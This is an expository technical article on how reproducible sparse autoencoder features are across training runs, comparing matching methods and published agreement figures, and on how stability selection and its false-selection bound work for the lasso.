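# Stability selection and subsampled lasso for reproducible sparse autoencoder features

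## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what can differ between two training runs?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The SAE learns this list during training, and researchers interpret its entries as concepts that the larger network uses. A second SAE trained on the same activity often learns a partly different list. The lasso, a regression method that picks a few variables out of many, has a similar problem because it may pick different variables when the data change slightly. One remedy, stability selection, is to refit the lasso on many random half-samples of the data and keep the variables that recur. How well this remedy works for SAEs depends on how closely an SAE resembles a lasso and on what makes two training runs differ.

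### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every layer, computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model that is still a popular test case, this vector has 768 entries.

Single entries seldom mean anything tidy. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their explanation is superposition: a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, which works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. On that view an activation vector $x$ is approximately

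$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, $z_i$ is the strength of that direction in this input, $b$ is a fixed offset, and nearly all the $z_i$ are zero. The full list of directions is the dictionary, one unit of the SAE together with its direction is a feature, and the list of strengths for one activation vector is its code.

An SAE computes the code with an encoder and turns it back into an activation vector with a decoder:

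$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b.$$

The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the directions $d_i$. The function $\sigma$ is the sparsifier, which makes most of the code zero, and two versions of it matter here. The older one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, together with a penalty on the size of the code. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained their SAEs this way, minimising

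$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|z\|_1,$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute strengths. They also held every direction at a fixed length. Without that constraint, training could double a direction and halve its strength, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and cuts the penalty for free.

The penalty also shrinks every strength toward zero, including those that ought to be large. Partly because of this, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. This makes the penalty unnecessary, so the main loss is the reconstruction error alone. At equal sparsity, their TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than the ReLU ones.

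In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2, about 21 for every dimension of the activation vector. They let 64 features be active on each token and trained each SAE on a billion activations. Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million features on GPT-4.

### The lasso inside the autoencoder

Suppose a statistician has an outcome $y$, measured many times, and a large table $X$ with one column for each variable that might explain it. The lasso chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

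$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|_1.$$

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression shrinkage and selection via the Lasso*, instead formulated the lasso as least squares with a cap on the sum of the absolute coefficients, and observed that such a cap tends to make some coefficients exactly zero. The variables with non-zero coefficients are called the support. The capped and penalised forms are equivalent, in that every $\lambda$ has a cap that gives the same solutions.

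Now freeze a dictionary $D$ and ask for the best code of one activation vector, after subtracting the offset. In *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) write this problem as

$$\min_{z}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

which is the lasso with other letters. A ReLU SAE adds only the requirement that no strength be negative.

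| Lasso regression | Coding one activation, dictionary frozen | Size in the GPT-2 example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome $y$ | Activation vector $x$ | 768 numbers |
| Variable (column of $X$) | Direction of one feature | 16,384 columns |
| Coefficients $\beta$ | Code $z$ | 16,384 numbers, 64 of them non-zero |
| Observation (row of $X$) | One coordinate of the activation vector | 768 rows |

The observations in this regression (last row of the table) are the coordinates of a single activation vector, so drawing a random half of the *tokens* does not change the regression. Tokens matter at a separate level, where the dictionary is learned.

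TopK's counterpart is the slightly different problem of minimising the reconstruction error using at most $k$ features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case. The lasso is the usual tractable substitute.

An SAE solves neither problem. Its encoder makes a single pass, a matrix multiplication followed by the sparsifier. If the directions were all perpendicular, taking the dot product of $x$ with each direction, subtracting $\lambda$ and zeroing the negatives would give the exact non-negative lasso solution. When directions overlap, the results can differ. Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the activation is exactly the first of them, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The lasso returns strengths of 0.9 and 0, because the first direction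 already explains everything that the second could. The single pass returns 0.9 and 0.5, so an absent feature appears active.

A trained encoder's weights can differ from the dictionary's, which lets it correct for some of this overlap, but not all. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that when features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active together, no encoder of this form recovers every sparse code, even where an ideal solver could. This is because all 16,384 numbers entering the sparsifier are linear functions of the same 768, so they always lie in a 768-dimensional slice of the space. The shortfall is called the amortisation gap. One can avoid it after training by discarding the encoder, keeping the decoder frozen and solving for each code separately, but this takes much more computation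 per input.

The standard reason for accepting the gap is that classical sparse coding needs a separate optimisation for every activation, while a shared encoder needs none (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*). Bricken and colleagues, who tried several classical methods first, had a second reason. They worried that a strong solver might find features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as the model's own layers.

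The larger difference from the lasso is that an SAE also learns $D$. Dictionary learning, the classical version of this task, minimises the same objective summed over all activations, with both the dictionary and the codes free. Mairal and colleagues point out that this problem is convex in either the dictionary or the codes when the other is fixed, but not in the two together. In a convex problem, the average of two best solutions is also a best solution. Swapping the first two columns of a best dictionary, and swapping the codes to match, gives a second solution that reconstructs the data equally well. Averaging the two solutions replaces both columns with their mean, which generally gives a worse result.

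Swapped columns are harmless because they can be put back in order, but the loss of convexity matters. The lasso is convex, so any sound solver reaches the same minimum from any starting point, and for a fixed $\lambda$ only a change in the data can change the answer (ties between equally good solutions aside). Dictionary learning is not convex, so gradient descent from two starting points may settle on dictionaries that differ even after their columns are reordered.

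Recurring features are also harder to count in SAEs. In a regression on gene activity, column 412 is the same gene in every refit, so it is easy to count how often the lasso selects it. Retraining an SAE produces new columns, so someone first has to decide which of them match the old ones.

### What changes from run to run

The most obvious possible difference between two training runs is their starting weights, which are random numbers determined by a single number called the seed. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so one set of random directions sets the starting point for both. In a TopK SAE, the reconstruction loss adjusts a feature only on inputs where that feature is among the $k$ strongest, so its starting direction determines which inputs shape it first.

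The order of the training data is a separate source of randomness. Gerasimov and colleagues keep a store of about 262,000 activations and draw 8,192 of them at random for each training step. They deliberately used the same seed for these draws in every run, so that only the starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also showed every SAE the same data in the same order, so their figure of 30% shared features on Llama 3 8B reflects differences in starting weights alone. Sharing the order isolates the effect of the starting weights, but Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), who also did this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that it likely makes the features of different runs easier to match.

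Two runs can also train on different samples of activations, the source of chance that a statistician would think of first. SAE training rarely has a fixed data set from which to draw a half-sample. Usually, text streams through the frozen language model, activations fill a buffer, and training uses each selected activation once before fresh text replaces it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) follows this arrangement and varies the sample by keeping 1%, 5%, 10% or all of every buffer while holding the other training settings fixed. Order and sample are hard to separate in such a stream. If a run stops after a billion tokens of a larger corpus, reshuffling the corpus changes both which tokens the run uses and their order.

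Researchers can also choose different settings for each run, including the dictionary width, the value of $k$, the sparsifier and the length of training. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries and larger $k$ lower the overlap between seeds, and that longer training raises it. Comparing dictionaries of different widths is not the same as repeating a run, because a wider dictionary may replace one general feature with several specific ones without either dictionary being wrong.

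To compare two dictionaries, researchers match each feature in one with a feature in the other that points in a similar direction, as measured by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They usually count the pair as the same feature if the similarity is at least 0.7.

### Why the same feature should come back

How much a mismatch matters depends on how one wants to use the feature. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on apostrophes, and removing it from the model's activations mainly made a following "s" less likely. If retraining almost never recovered this feature, the result would still hold, because anyone with the saved direction could repeat the intervention. But the result would not show that the model has a unit for apostrophes, since another run would have divided the same activity differently.

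Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by turning a feature up or down, is an intermediate case. A steering direction that works is useful whichever training run produced it. But a safety team that monitors or suppresses a single feature for some behaviour assumes that the feature covers the behaviour, and a different seed might have spread it over several features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that severe inconsistency can turn steering, unlearning and ablation studies into "seed-dependent artifacts". Projects that reuse the same published SAE and its feature descriptions all share this risk.

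Differences between runs most undermine claims that a model does not represent something. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored as accurate on an automatic test. The feature's assigned counterpart in a second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters embedded in longer words. A researcher with only the second SAE might well have concluded that the model does not represent such citations. This is a serious obstacle for people who hope to list all of a model's features and use the list to check that it will never lie.

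A few researchers check that a dictionary is stable across training runs before they build on it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a 2025 paper whose taxonomies rest on SAE features, reports retraining one SAE five times and finding that 93% of features matched on average, though the SAE had only 15 features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss in every SAE evaluation.

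Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a "bare minimum", because if true features exist, runs that contradict each other cannot all have found them. Agreement does not prove that the runs found the true features, however. Song and colleagues caution that a perfectly consistent dictionary can still yield explanations that are plausible but unfaithful to what the model computes.

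## How much of a dictionary comes back when training is repeated?

Published figures range from 30% to above 80%, depending on the SAE and on how researchers count. Paulo and Belrose reported the lowest, 30%, for SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Song and colleagues obtained an agreement score of 0.82 out of 1 on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and argue that high consistency is attainable with the right choices. The three groups used different measures, which explains part of the disagreement.

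### Pairing the features

Any comparison starts with the cosine similarity between every feature in run A and every feature in run B. For directions of length one, this is the dot product $d_i \cdot d'_j$.

The cheapest method gives each feature in A its nearest neighbour in B, and lets several features in A share a neighbour. One-to-one matching forbids sharing. It looks for the reordering $\pi$ of B's features that maximises the total similarity,

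$$\sum_i d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)},$$

which a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds exactly. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of features, and Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor for dictionaries of 65,536.

Nearest-neighbour pairing and one-to-one matching can disagree. Suppose two features in A have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with the same feature in B, and the only other free feature in B has similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 with them. Nearest-neighbour pairing finds a good match for both. One-to-one matching maximises total similarity, so it assigns the shared match to the feature at 0.8 and leaves the other with a poor match at 0.3, because 0.3 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. In practice such conflicts are rare. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of matched features under the two methods overlapped by 98%, and Paulo and Belrose's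 share of common features barely changed when they switched methods.

Either way, every feature gets a partner, even a bad one, so a threshold is needed to separate real counterparts from poor matches. Paulo and Belrose run the one-to-one matching twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights, which determine when a feature fires. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings choose the same partner and both similarities reach 0.7. An earlier write-up from EleutherAI, their research group, justifies this threshold on the grounds that it excludes more than 99% of the features on which the two matchings disagree. Gerasimov and colleagues use the same threshold but apply it only to the decoder. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average nearest-neighbour similarity, the share of features above 0.7 and the stricter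 Paulo and Belrose count, which makes its results easier to compare with those of other studies.

Some independent evidence supports a threshold in this region. Song and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from the text that activates it most, then rate the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and the worst-matched pairs averaged 1.7. Paulo and Belrose's similarities also fall into a high cluster and a low one, so most features are not near the threshold. Any single threshold is still partly a matter of judgment, so *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which counts near-duplicate features within one dictionary, repeats its count at four thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

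### From pairs to a score

Song and colleagues avoid the threshold altogether. Their measure, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching of two dictionaries with $F$ features each:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F} |d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}|.$$

The absolute value treats a direction and its exact opposite as the same feature. Because the score is an average, it can be the same for a dictionary in which every feature came back slightly rotated and one in which four-fifths came back exactly and the rest did not come back. That difference matters a lot to someone interested in one particular feature.

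Gerasimov and colleagues instead estimate a probability for each feature. They pick one of their 96 runs as the anchor and count, for each of its features, how many of the other $N = 95$ runs contain a nearest neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.7. If that count is $X_i$, the estimated reappearance probability is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{N}.$$

If the seeds are independent, $X_i$ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 95 tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of $\hat p_i$ is $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/N}$, which is at most about 0.05 here. With only two runs, every estimate would be 0 or 1.

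They call a feature stable if $\hat p_i \geq 0.95$, which means it reappeared in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and unstable if $\hat p_i \leq 0.05$, which means at most 4. In their main setting, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. A feature is unlikely to be labeled stable by luck, since one with a true reappearance probability of 0.9 would meet the threshold only about 3% of the time. But only the starting weights varied between these runs, so $\hat p_i$ could be quite different from a statistician's selection frequency, which comes from redrawing the data.

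The average of $\hat p_i$ over all features is also the expected share of features that a single further run would recover. So Paulo and Belrose's 30% should be compared with Gerasimov and colleagues' 75%, not their 52%, which counts only features that come back in nearly every run.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | SAE | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Share with the same partner in encoder and decoder, both at 0.7 | 30% |
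| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | As above | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Average reappearance probability, decoder at 0.7 | about 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 features | PW-MCC | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 features | PW-MCC | 0.79 |

The two figures for Pythia-160M, 42% and 0.82, are closer than they look. Song and colleagues found that 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so at most 83% of the features could pass a threshold of 0.7, and the true share is probably lower. Paulo and Belrose's encoder requirement can only lower their count further. They also trained a dictionary twice as wide as Song and colleagues' on the output of a different part of the model.

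Song and colleagues also chose their settings for consistency. For each kind of SAE, they tried a range of sparsity levels and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia-160M, this was $k = 20$, the lowest value they tried. This is a fair way to support their claim about what consistency is attainable, but it gives little indication of how consistent an SAE tuned for reconstruction would be.

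A smaller $k$ generally seems to make features more stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK runs, the stable share fell from 62% at $k = 32$ to 50% at $k = 80$, while the unstable share rose from 5% to 12%. The effect may be drastic at higher values. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that stability follows an S-curve as training tokens increase at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, but stays near zero throughout the range tested at $k = 256$. Song and colleagues' synthetic data suggest that $k$ can also be too small. When they built activations with exactly 8 active features each, recovery of the true directions peaked at $k = 8$ and dropped faster below that value than above it.

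The evidence on width is more mixed than Paulo and Belrose's results alone suggest. In Gerasimov and colleagues' sweep, increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 features barely changed the stable share on layer 7 of GPT-2 (45% to 43%), but raised the unstable share on layer 7 of Pythia-160M from 6% to 47%. The 45% GPT-2 baseline is lower than the headline 52% for the same width and layer. On layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the wider dictionary had fewer unstable features. Width probably affects stability through related factors, such as how much training each feature gets, and a wider dictionary is not always less stable.

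Longer training raises agreement in all of these studies, but the gains shrink as training continues. Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens and still found about 8% of features unstable. The figures vary even when the main settings are the same. For an SAE of the same size on the same part of Pythia-160M, the EleutherAI write-up reports that 53% of features are shared, compared with 42% in Paulo and Belrose's later paper. The groups also disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent, partly because features that almost never fire lower an average such as PW-MCC.

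Reproducibility also differs greatly between common and rare features, which an overall figure doesn't show. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, matched features had an average similarity of 0.51 if they fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 if they fired more than 26,700 times. Song and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. In simulations where some groups of concepts were much more common than others, the number of SAE features devoted to a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34. A group ten times rarer would therefore get about 1/22 as many features, too few to represent its concepts separately, and different runs would merge or drop different ones. However, Paulo and Belrose found a good number of features that fired often but had no counterpart in other runs.

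Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained with nine different seeds and found that about 35% of features appeared in only one of the nine. The number of these features fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero. They conclude that SAE features are a useful way of dividing activation space, but not necessarily the list of features that the model truly uses.

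Song and colleagues' simulations, in which the true features are known, complicate that conclusion. When they gave an SAE 160 features to learn 80 true ones, its dictionary scored 0.95 against the truth, but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other. An SAE with spare capacity can learn several approximate versions of one true feature, and these versions can differ between runs. When they gave it 80 features to learn 800 true ones, both scores were lower (0.75 and 0.60). Runs can therefore disagree about real features that they have all found, as well as about real features that most of them have missed. Nobody knows how many true features a language model has, or whether the notion even makes sense, so the agreement score alone cannot show which case applies. SAEs on large models are more likely to have too little capacity than too much, which makes missed features the more plausible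 explanation for rare concepts.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

A similarity of 0.7 sounds modest, and in two or three dimensions it would be. In 768 dimensions it is extraordinary. For two independent random directions in $d$ dimensions,

$$\Pr(\cos \geq t) \leq e^{-dt^2/2}.$$

With $d = 768$ and $t = 0.7$ the exponent is $-188$, and the probability is below $10^{-81}$. Comparing every feature in one dictionary of 16,384 with every feature in another involves about 268 million pairs, which raises the bound on the probability of any coincidental match to only $e^{-168}$.

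The same inequality gives a rough ceiling for the best match that a random dictionary can offer. Among $F$ random directions, the closest one to a given direction has a similarity of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 9.70}{768}} \approx 0.16.$$

The average is slightly lower, near 0.14. Song and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-160M have this width and dimension, so their score of 0.82 is more than five times the average for two random dictionaries.

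Reporting a score next to its random baseline is called null calibration. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, does this by computing the same matched similarity for two random Gaussian dictionaries of the same size. This matters most for SAEs that have not trained for long. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained TopK SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass over the data), but the similarity between seeds was still indistinguishable from that of random dictionaries. The similarity then rose for more than 1,000 further epochs and levelled off at 0.73.

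Liu's similarity of 0.73 is 2.44 times the random baseline, so the baseline is about 0.30. That is twice the baseline for GPT-2, because the small transformer's activations have only 128 dimensions. On Pythia-410M, Liu reports similarities of 4.3 to 4.7 times random, but these are lower in absolute terms. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions and therefore a lower baseline, and 4.7 times that baseline is a cosine of at most about 0.63. Reporting both the raw similarity and the baseline is safer than reporting only their ratio.

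*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (also titled *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*) found the same gap when compute was limited. Reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity of directions between runs was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training brought the directions into agreement, but agreement about when features fire and what they do lagged behind. The study also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. Nine runs yield 36 pairs, but the pairs share runs, so error bars that assume 36 independent measurements will be too narrow.

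An SAE can reconstruct activations well with directions that are no better than random, because a dictionary has many more directions than the space has dimensions and an encoder can learn to use whatever directions it gets. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by freezing parts of the SAE at random values, in one version the entire decoder. These baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features suffice to detect a concept (0.69 against 0.72). Two SAEs with separately drawn frozen decoders would, by construction, agree only at the chance level, so good scores on the usual tests are no evidence that a dictionary would come back if training were repeated.

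### Matches that are neither chance nor discovery

The calculation above rules out coincidence only between independent dictionaries. Two training runs on the same model can have other things in common, and those can also produce matches.

Dictionaries from different runs can agree simply because the runs started from the same point. Archetypal SAEs, which tie each direction to points derived from the training data, had a reputation for being unusually stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that the runs behind this reputation began with identical decoders, so the distance between their dictionaries was zero before training, and their final agreement was mostly left over from that start. It proposes plotting the distance between runs over the course of training to reveal this problem. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts show the desired pattern, beginning far apart and moving closer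 together. Paulo and Belrose report a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. They learned from its makers that every SAE in it began from the same seed, and they suspect that another group's success in matching features across layers depends on this.

Training procedures can create agreement as well. Some recipes periodically reset features that have stopped firing. Liu found that these resets raised the similarity between seeds to 0.89 at epoch 10, but it later decayed below that of runs without resets, so measuring only at epoch 10 would have been very misleading.

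Different SAEs might also find the same features because of something generic about text or transformers, rather than anything the model learned. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, and unstable features dominated across a wide range of thresholds, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. This is good evidence that the recurring features in the ordinary GPT-2 depend on what it learned. It does not show that GPT-2 computes with these features, since all the SAEs also share an architecture and a loss function that bias them towards some directions.

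### Does a matched feature do the same thing?

Two features can point in the same direction but fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features are interchangeable in models that process images. For each pair of matched features from SAEs trained with different seeds, Li removed one feature from the model's activations, separately removed the other, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

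In three settings with 2,560 matched pairs each, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. Every pair that passed had similarities above 0.7 for both its encoder and decoder directions, but in the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with similarities that high still failed. That setting also had the densest SAEs, with about 552 features active at once, so its 12% pass rate may not hold for sparser ones. As a control, Li matched features into SAEs whose decoders stayed random. None of those pairs passed, although the SAEs still explained 81% to 89% of the variance in the activations.

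Some algebra explains why 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. At the layer where the edit happens, the squared difference between what the two features contribute, relative to the first feature's contribution, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the directions, $\rho$ the cosine similarity of their strengths across inputs, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The best possible $r$ brings this down to $1 - (c\rho)^2$. For two features that fire in perfect step ($\rho = 1$) with directions at 0.7, the error is still 0.51, twice what Li allows. Getting it down to 0.25 takes a similarity of at least 0.87, and more if the firing patterns differ at all. When Li fitted thresholds to predict which pairs would pass, the decoder threshold came out at 0.96.

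A feature at 0.7 is therefore recognisably similar to its match, which may be enough for people who only want to know whether a concept turns up again. Someone who plans to remove the feature needs a stricter test. Li also found that 50, 211 and 368 of the 640 features sampled in each setting passed with their matches in all four other seeds.

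## What does stability selection do, and what does it guarantee for the lasso?

In regression, stability selection can count how often each variable recurs across half-samples without having to match variables between them. Unlike the agreement scores that SAE researchers use, it also has a theorem that limits the expected number of false selections. But the theorem covers only mistakes that arise by chance, and correlated variables can make the lasso repeat the same mistake on nearly every half-sample.

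### Why the lasso's choices are unstable

Suppose the expression levels of two genes rise and fall together, and both predict a disease. Once the lasso has given one gene a nonzero coefficient, the other can explain little of what remains, so a few patients may determine which gene is selected. The lasso may select the other gene when fitted to a different half of the patients.

Correlation can also make the lasso choose wrongly however much data it has. Let $S$ be the set of variables that truly matter, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of correlations between variables. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, proved that in large samples the lasso finds $S$ if, and almost only if, every irrelevant variable $k$ satisfies the irrepresentable condition:

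$$\left|\Sigma_{kS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)\right| < 1.$$

The first two factors give the coefficients for predicting variable $k$ from the true variables, so the condition limits how well the true variables can jointly reproduce an irrelevant variable.

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2009), the paper that introduced the method, gives a small example. The outcome is $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are uncorrelated, and an irrelevant variable $X_3$ has correlation $\rho$ with each of them. The left-hand side of the condition is then $2\rho$, so the condition fails when $\rho$ is above 0.5. The lasso shrinks both true coefficients, which leaves a little of the effect of $X_1$ and $X_2$ unexplained. It selects a variable once that variable's correlation with the unexplained part reaches a threshold that depends on $\lambda$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are exactly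 at this threshold. At $\rho = 0.6$, if $X_3$ were left out, its correlation with the unexplained part would be $2\rho = 1.2$ times the threshold, so the lasso selects it too. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the unexplained part and the threshold together, so changing the penalty does not help.

When the condition fails, the lasso's coefficients may still be close to their true values even though the support is wrong. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) studies this case and evaluates the lasso by the error in its coefficients.

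Even when the condition holds, the user still has to choose $\lambda$. The usual method, cross-validation, picks the penalty whose model best predicts held-out data, but it tends to select too many variables. In *Integrated path stability selection*, Melikechi and Miller (2024) simulated 200 observations of 1,000 independent variables, 20 of which mattered. The cross-validated lasso selected about 14 of those 20 and more than 50 that didn't matter.

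### The procedure

Stability selection wraps around the lasso, or around any other method that selects variables:

1. Draw half of the $n$ observations at random, without replacement.
2. Fit the lasso to that half at every penalty in a chosen range, and record which variables it selects at each penalty.
3. Repeat this many times. Meinshausen and Bühlmann find 100 half-samples sufficient.
4. For each variable and each penalty, compute the selection frequency, which is the share of half-samples in which the lasso selected that variable.
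5. Keep every variable whose highest frequency over the range reaches a threshold $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

The lower end of the penalty range needs care, because a lasso with almost no penalty selects almost everything. A practical way to set it is to cap the number of variables. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, let each fit run until $q$ variables have entered and then stop it. (They use boosting, which adds variables step by step, but the same rule works for the lasso as its penalty falls.)

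Stability selection requires modest extra computation. When variables outnumber observations, the computation for a lasso fit grows with the square of the number of observations, so a fit to half the data takes a quarter as much. A hundred of these half-data fits take as much computation as 25 full fits, about three times as much as tenfold cross-validation.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the method on data about riboflavin (vitamin B2) production in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, with 115 samples and the activity of 4,088 genes. They picked six genes at random from the 200 most strongly associated with production, and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples, using the same permutation for every gene. This preserved the correlations among the shuffled genes but broke their link to production, so the lasso makes an error whenever it selects one of them.

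On the full data, three of the six real genes stood out as the penalty fell, but the other three were indistinguishable from the shuffled ones. Cross-validation chose a penalty at which 14 shuffled genes were selected. With stability selection, the first four genes to emerge were all real. Shuffling made the test easier because it also removed the correlation between the noise genes and the six real ones, apart from chance correlations in a small sample, so no gene was in the position of $X_3$ above.

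### The bound and its proof

Let $V$ be the number of irrelevant variables that stability selection keeps, $p$ the number of variables, and $q$ the average number that the lasso selects on a half-sample, counting a variable if it enters at any penalty in the range. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that, for a threshold above one half,

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

For the riboflavin data with $\pi = 0.9$, a user who will tolerate one false selection on average can let the lasso select at most 57 genes per half-sample, since $57^2/(0.8 \times 4088) \approx 0.99$. The user doesn't need to estimate the noise level, which is hard to do when there are far more variables than observations.

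For the proof, let $r$ be the probability that the lasso selects a given irrelevant variable on a half-sample of fresh data.

**A limit on $r$.** The lasso selects $q$ of $p$ variables on average, so the average selection probability is $q/p$. The first assumption is that the lasso is no worse than random guessing, meaning that it selects true variables at least as readily as irrelevant ones. The average selection probability of the irrelevant variables is therefore at most $q/p$. The second assumption, exchangeability, is that the irrelevant variables are statistically interchangeable, so they all have the same selection probability. Hence $r \le q/p$.

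If we split the data at random into two disjoint halves, and the observations are independent draws from one distribution, then the halves are independent data sets. The lasso therefore selects a given variable on both halves with probability $r^2$, where $r$ is the probability that it selects the variable on one half.

**From frequency to joint selection.** For a given dataset, let $F$ be a variable's selection frequency, and let $J$ be the share of random splits in which the lasso selects it on both halves. The lasso selects the variable on two halves in those splits and on at most one half in the rest. The average number of halves per split is $2F$, so $2F \le 1 + J$, or $J \ge 2F - 1$. If $F = 0.9$, for example, the lasso selects the variable on both halves in at least 80% of splits.

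**Markov's inequality.** A non-negative quantity with mean $m$ reaches a level $t$ with probability at most $m/t$. Since $J$ has mean $r^2$,

$$\Pr(F \ge \pi) \;\le\; \Pr(J \ge 2\pi - 1) \;\le\; \frac{r^2}{2\pi - 1} \;\le\; \frac{(q/p)^2}{2\pi - 1}.$$

Adding this up over the irrelevant variables, of which there are at most $p$, gives the bound.

The result is useful because the argument uses two halves of the data. Suppose $p = 1000$, $q = 50$ and $\pi = 0.9$. Markov's inequality applied directly to $F$ would limit the false selections to $1000 \times 0.05/0.9 \approx 56$, which is more than the lasso selects. With the squared probability, the limit is about 3. The samples must be halves because the argument needs two disjoint samples of the same size that together use all the data. Hofner and colleagues point out that larger subsamples would need a separate bound.

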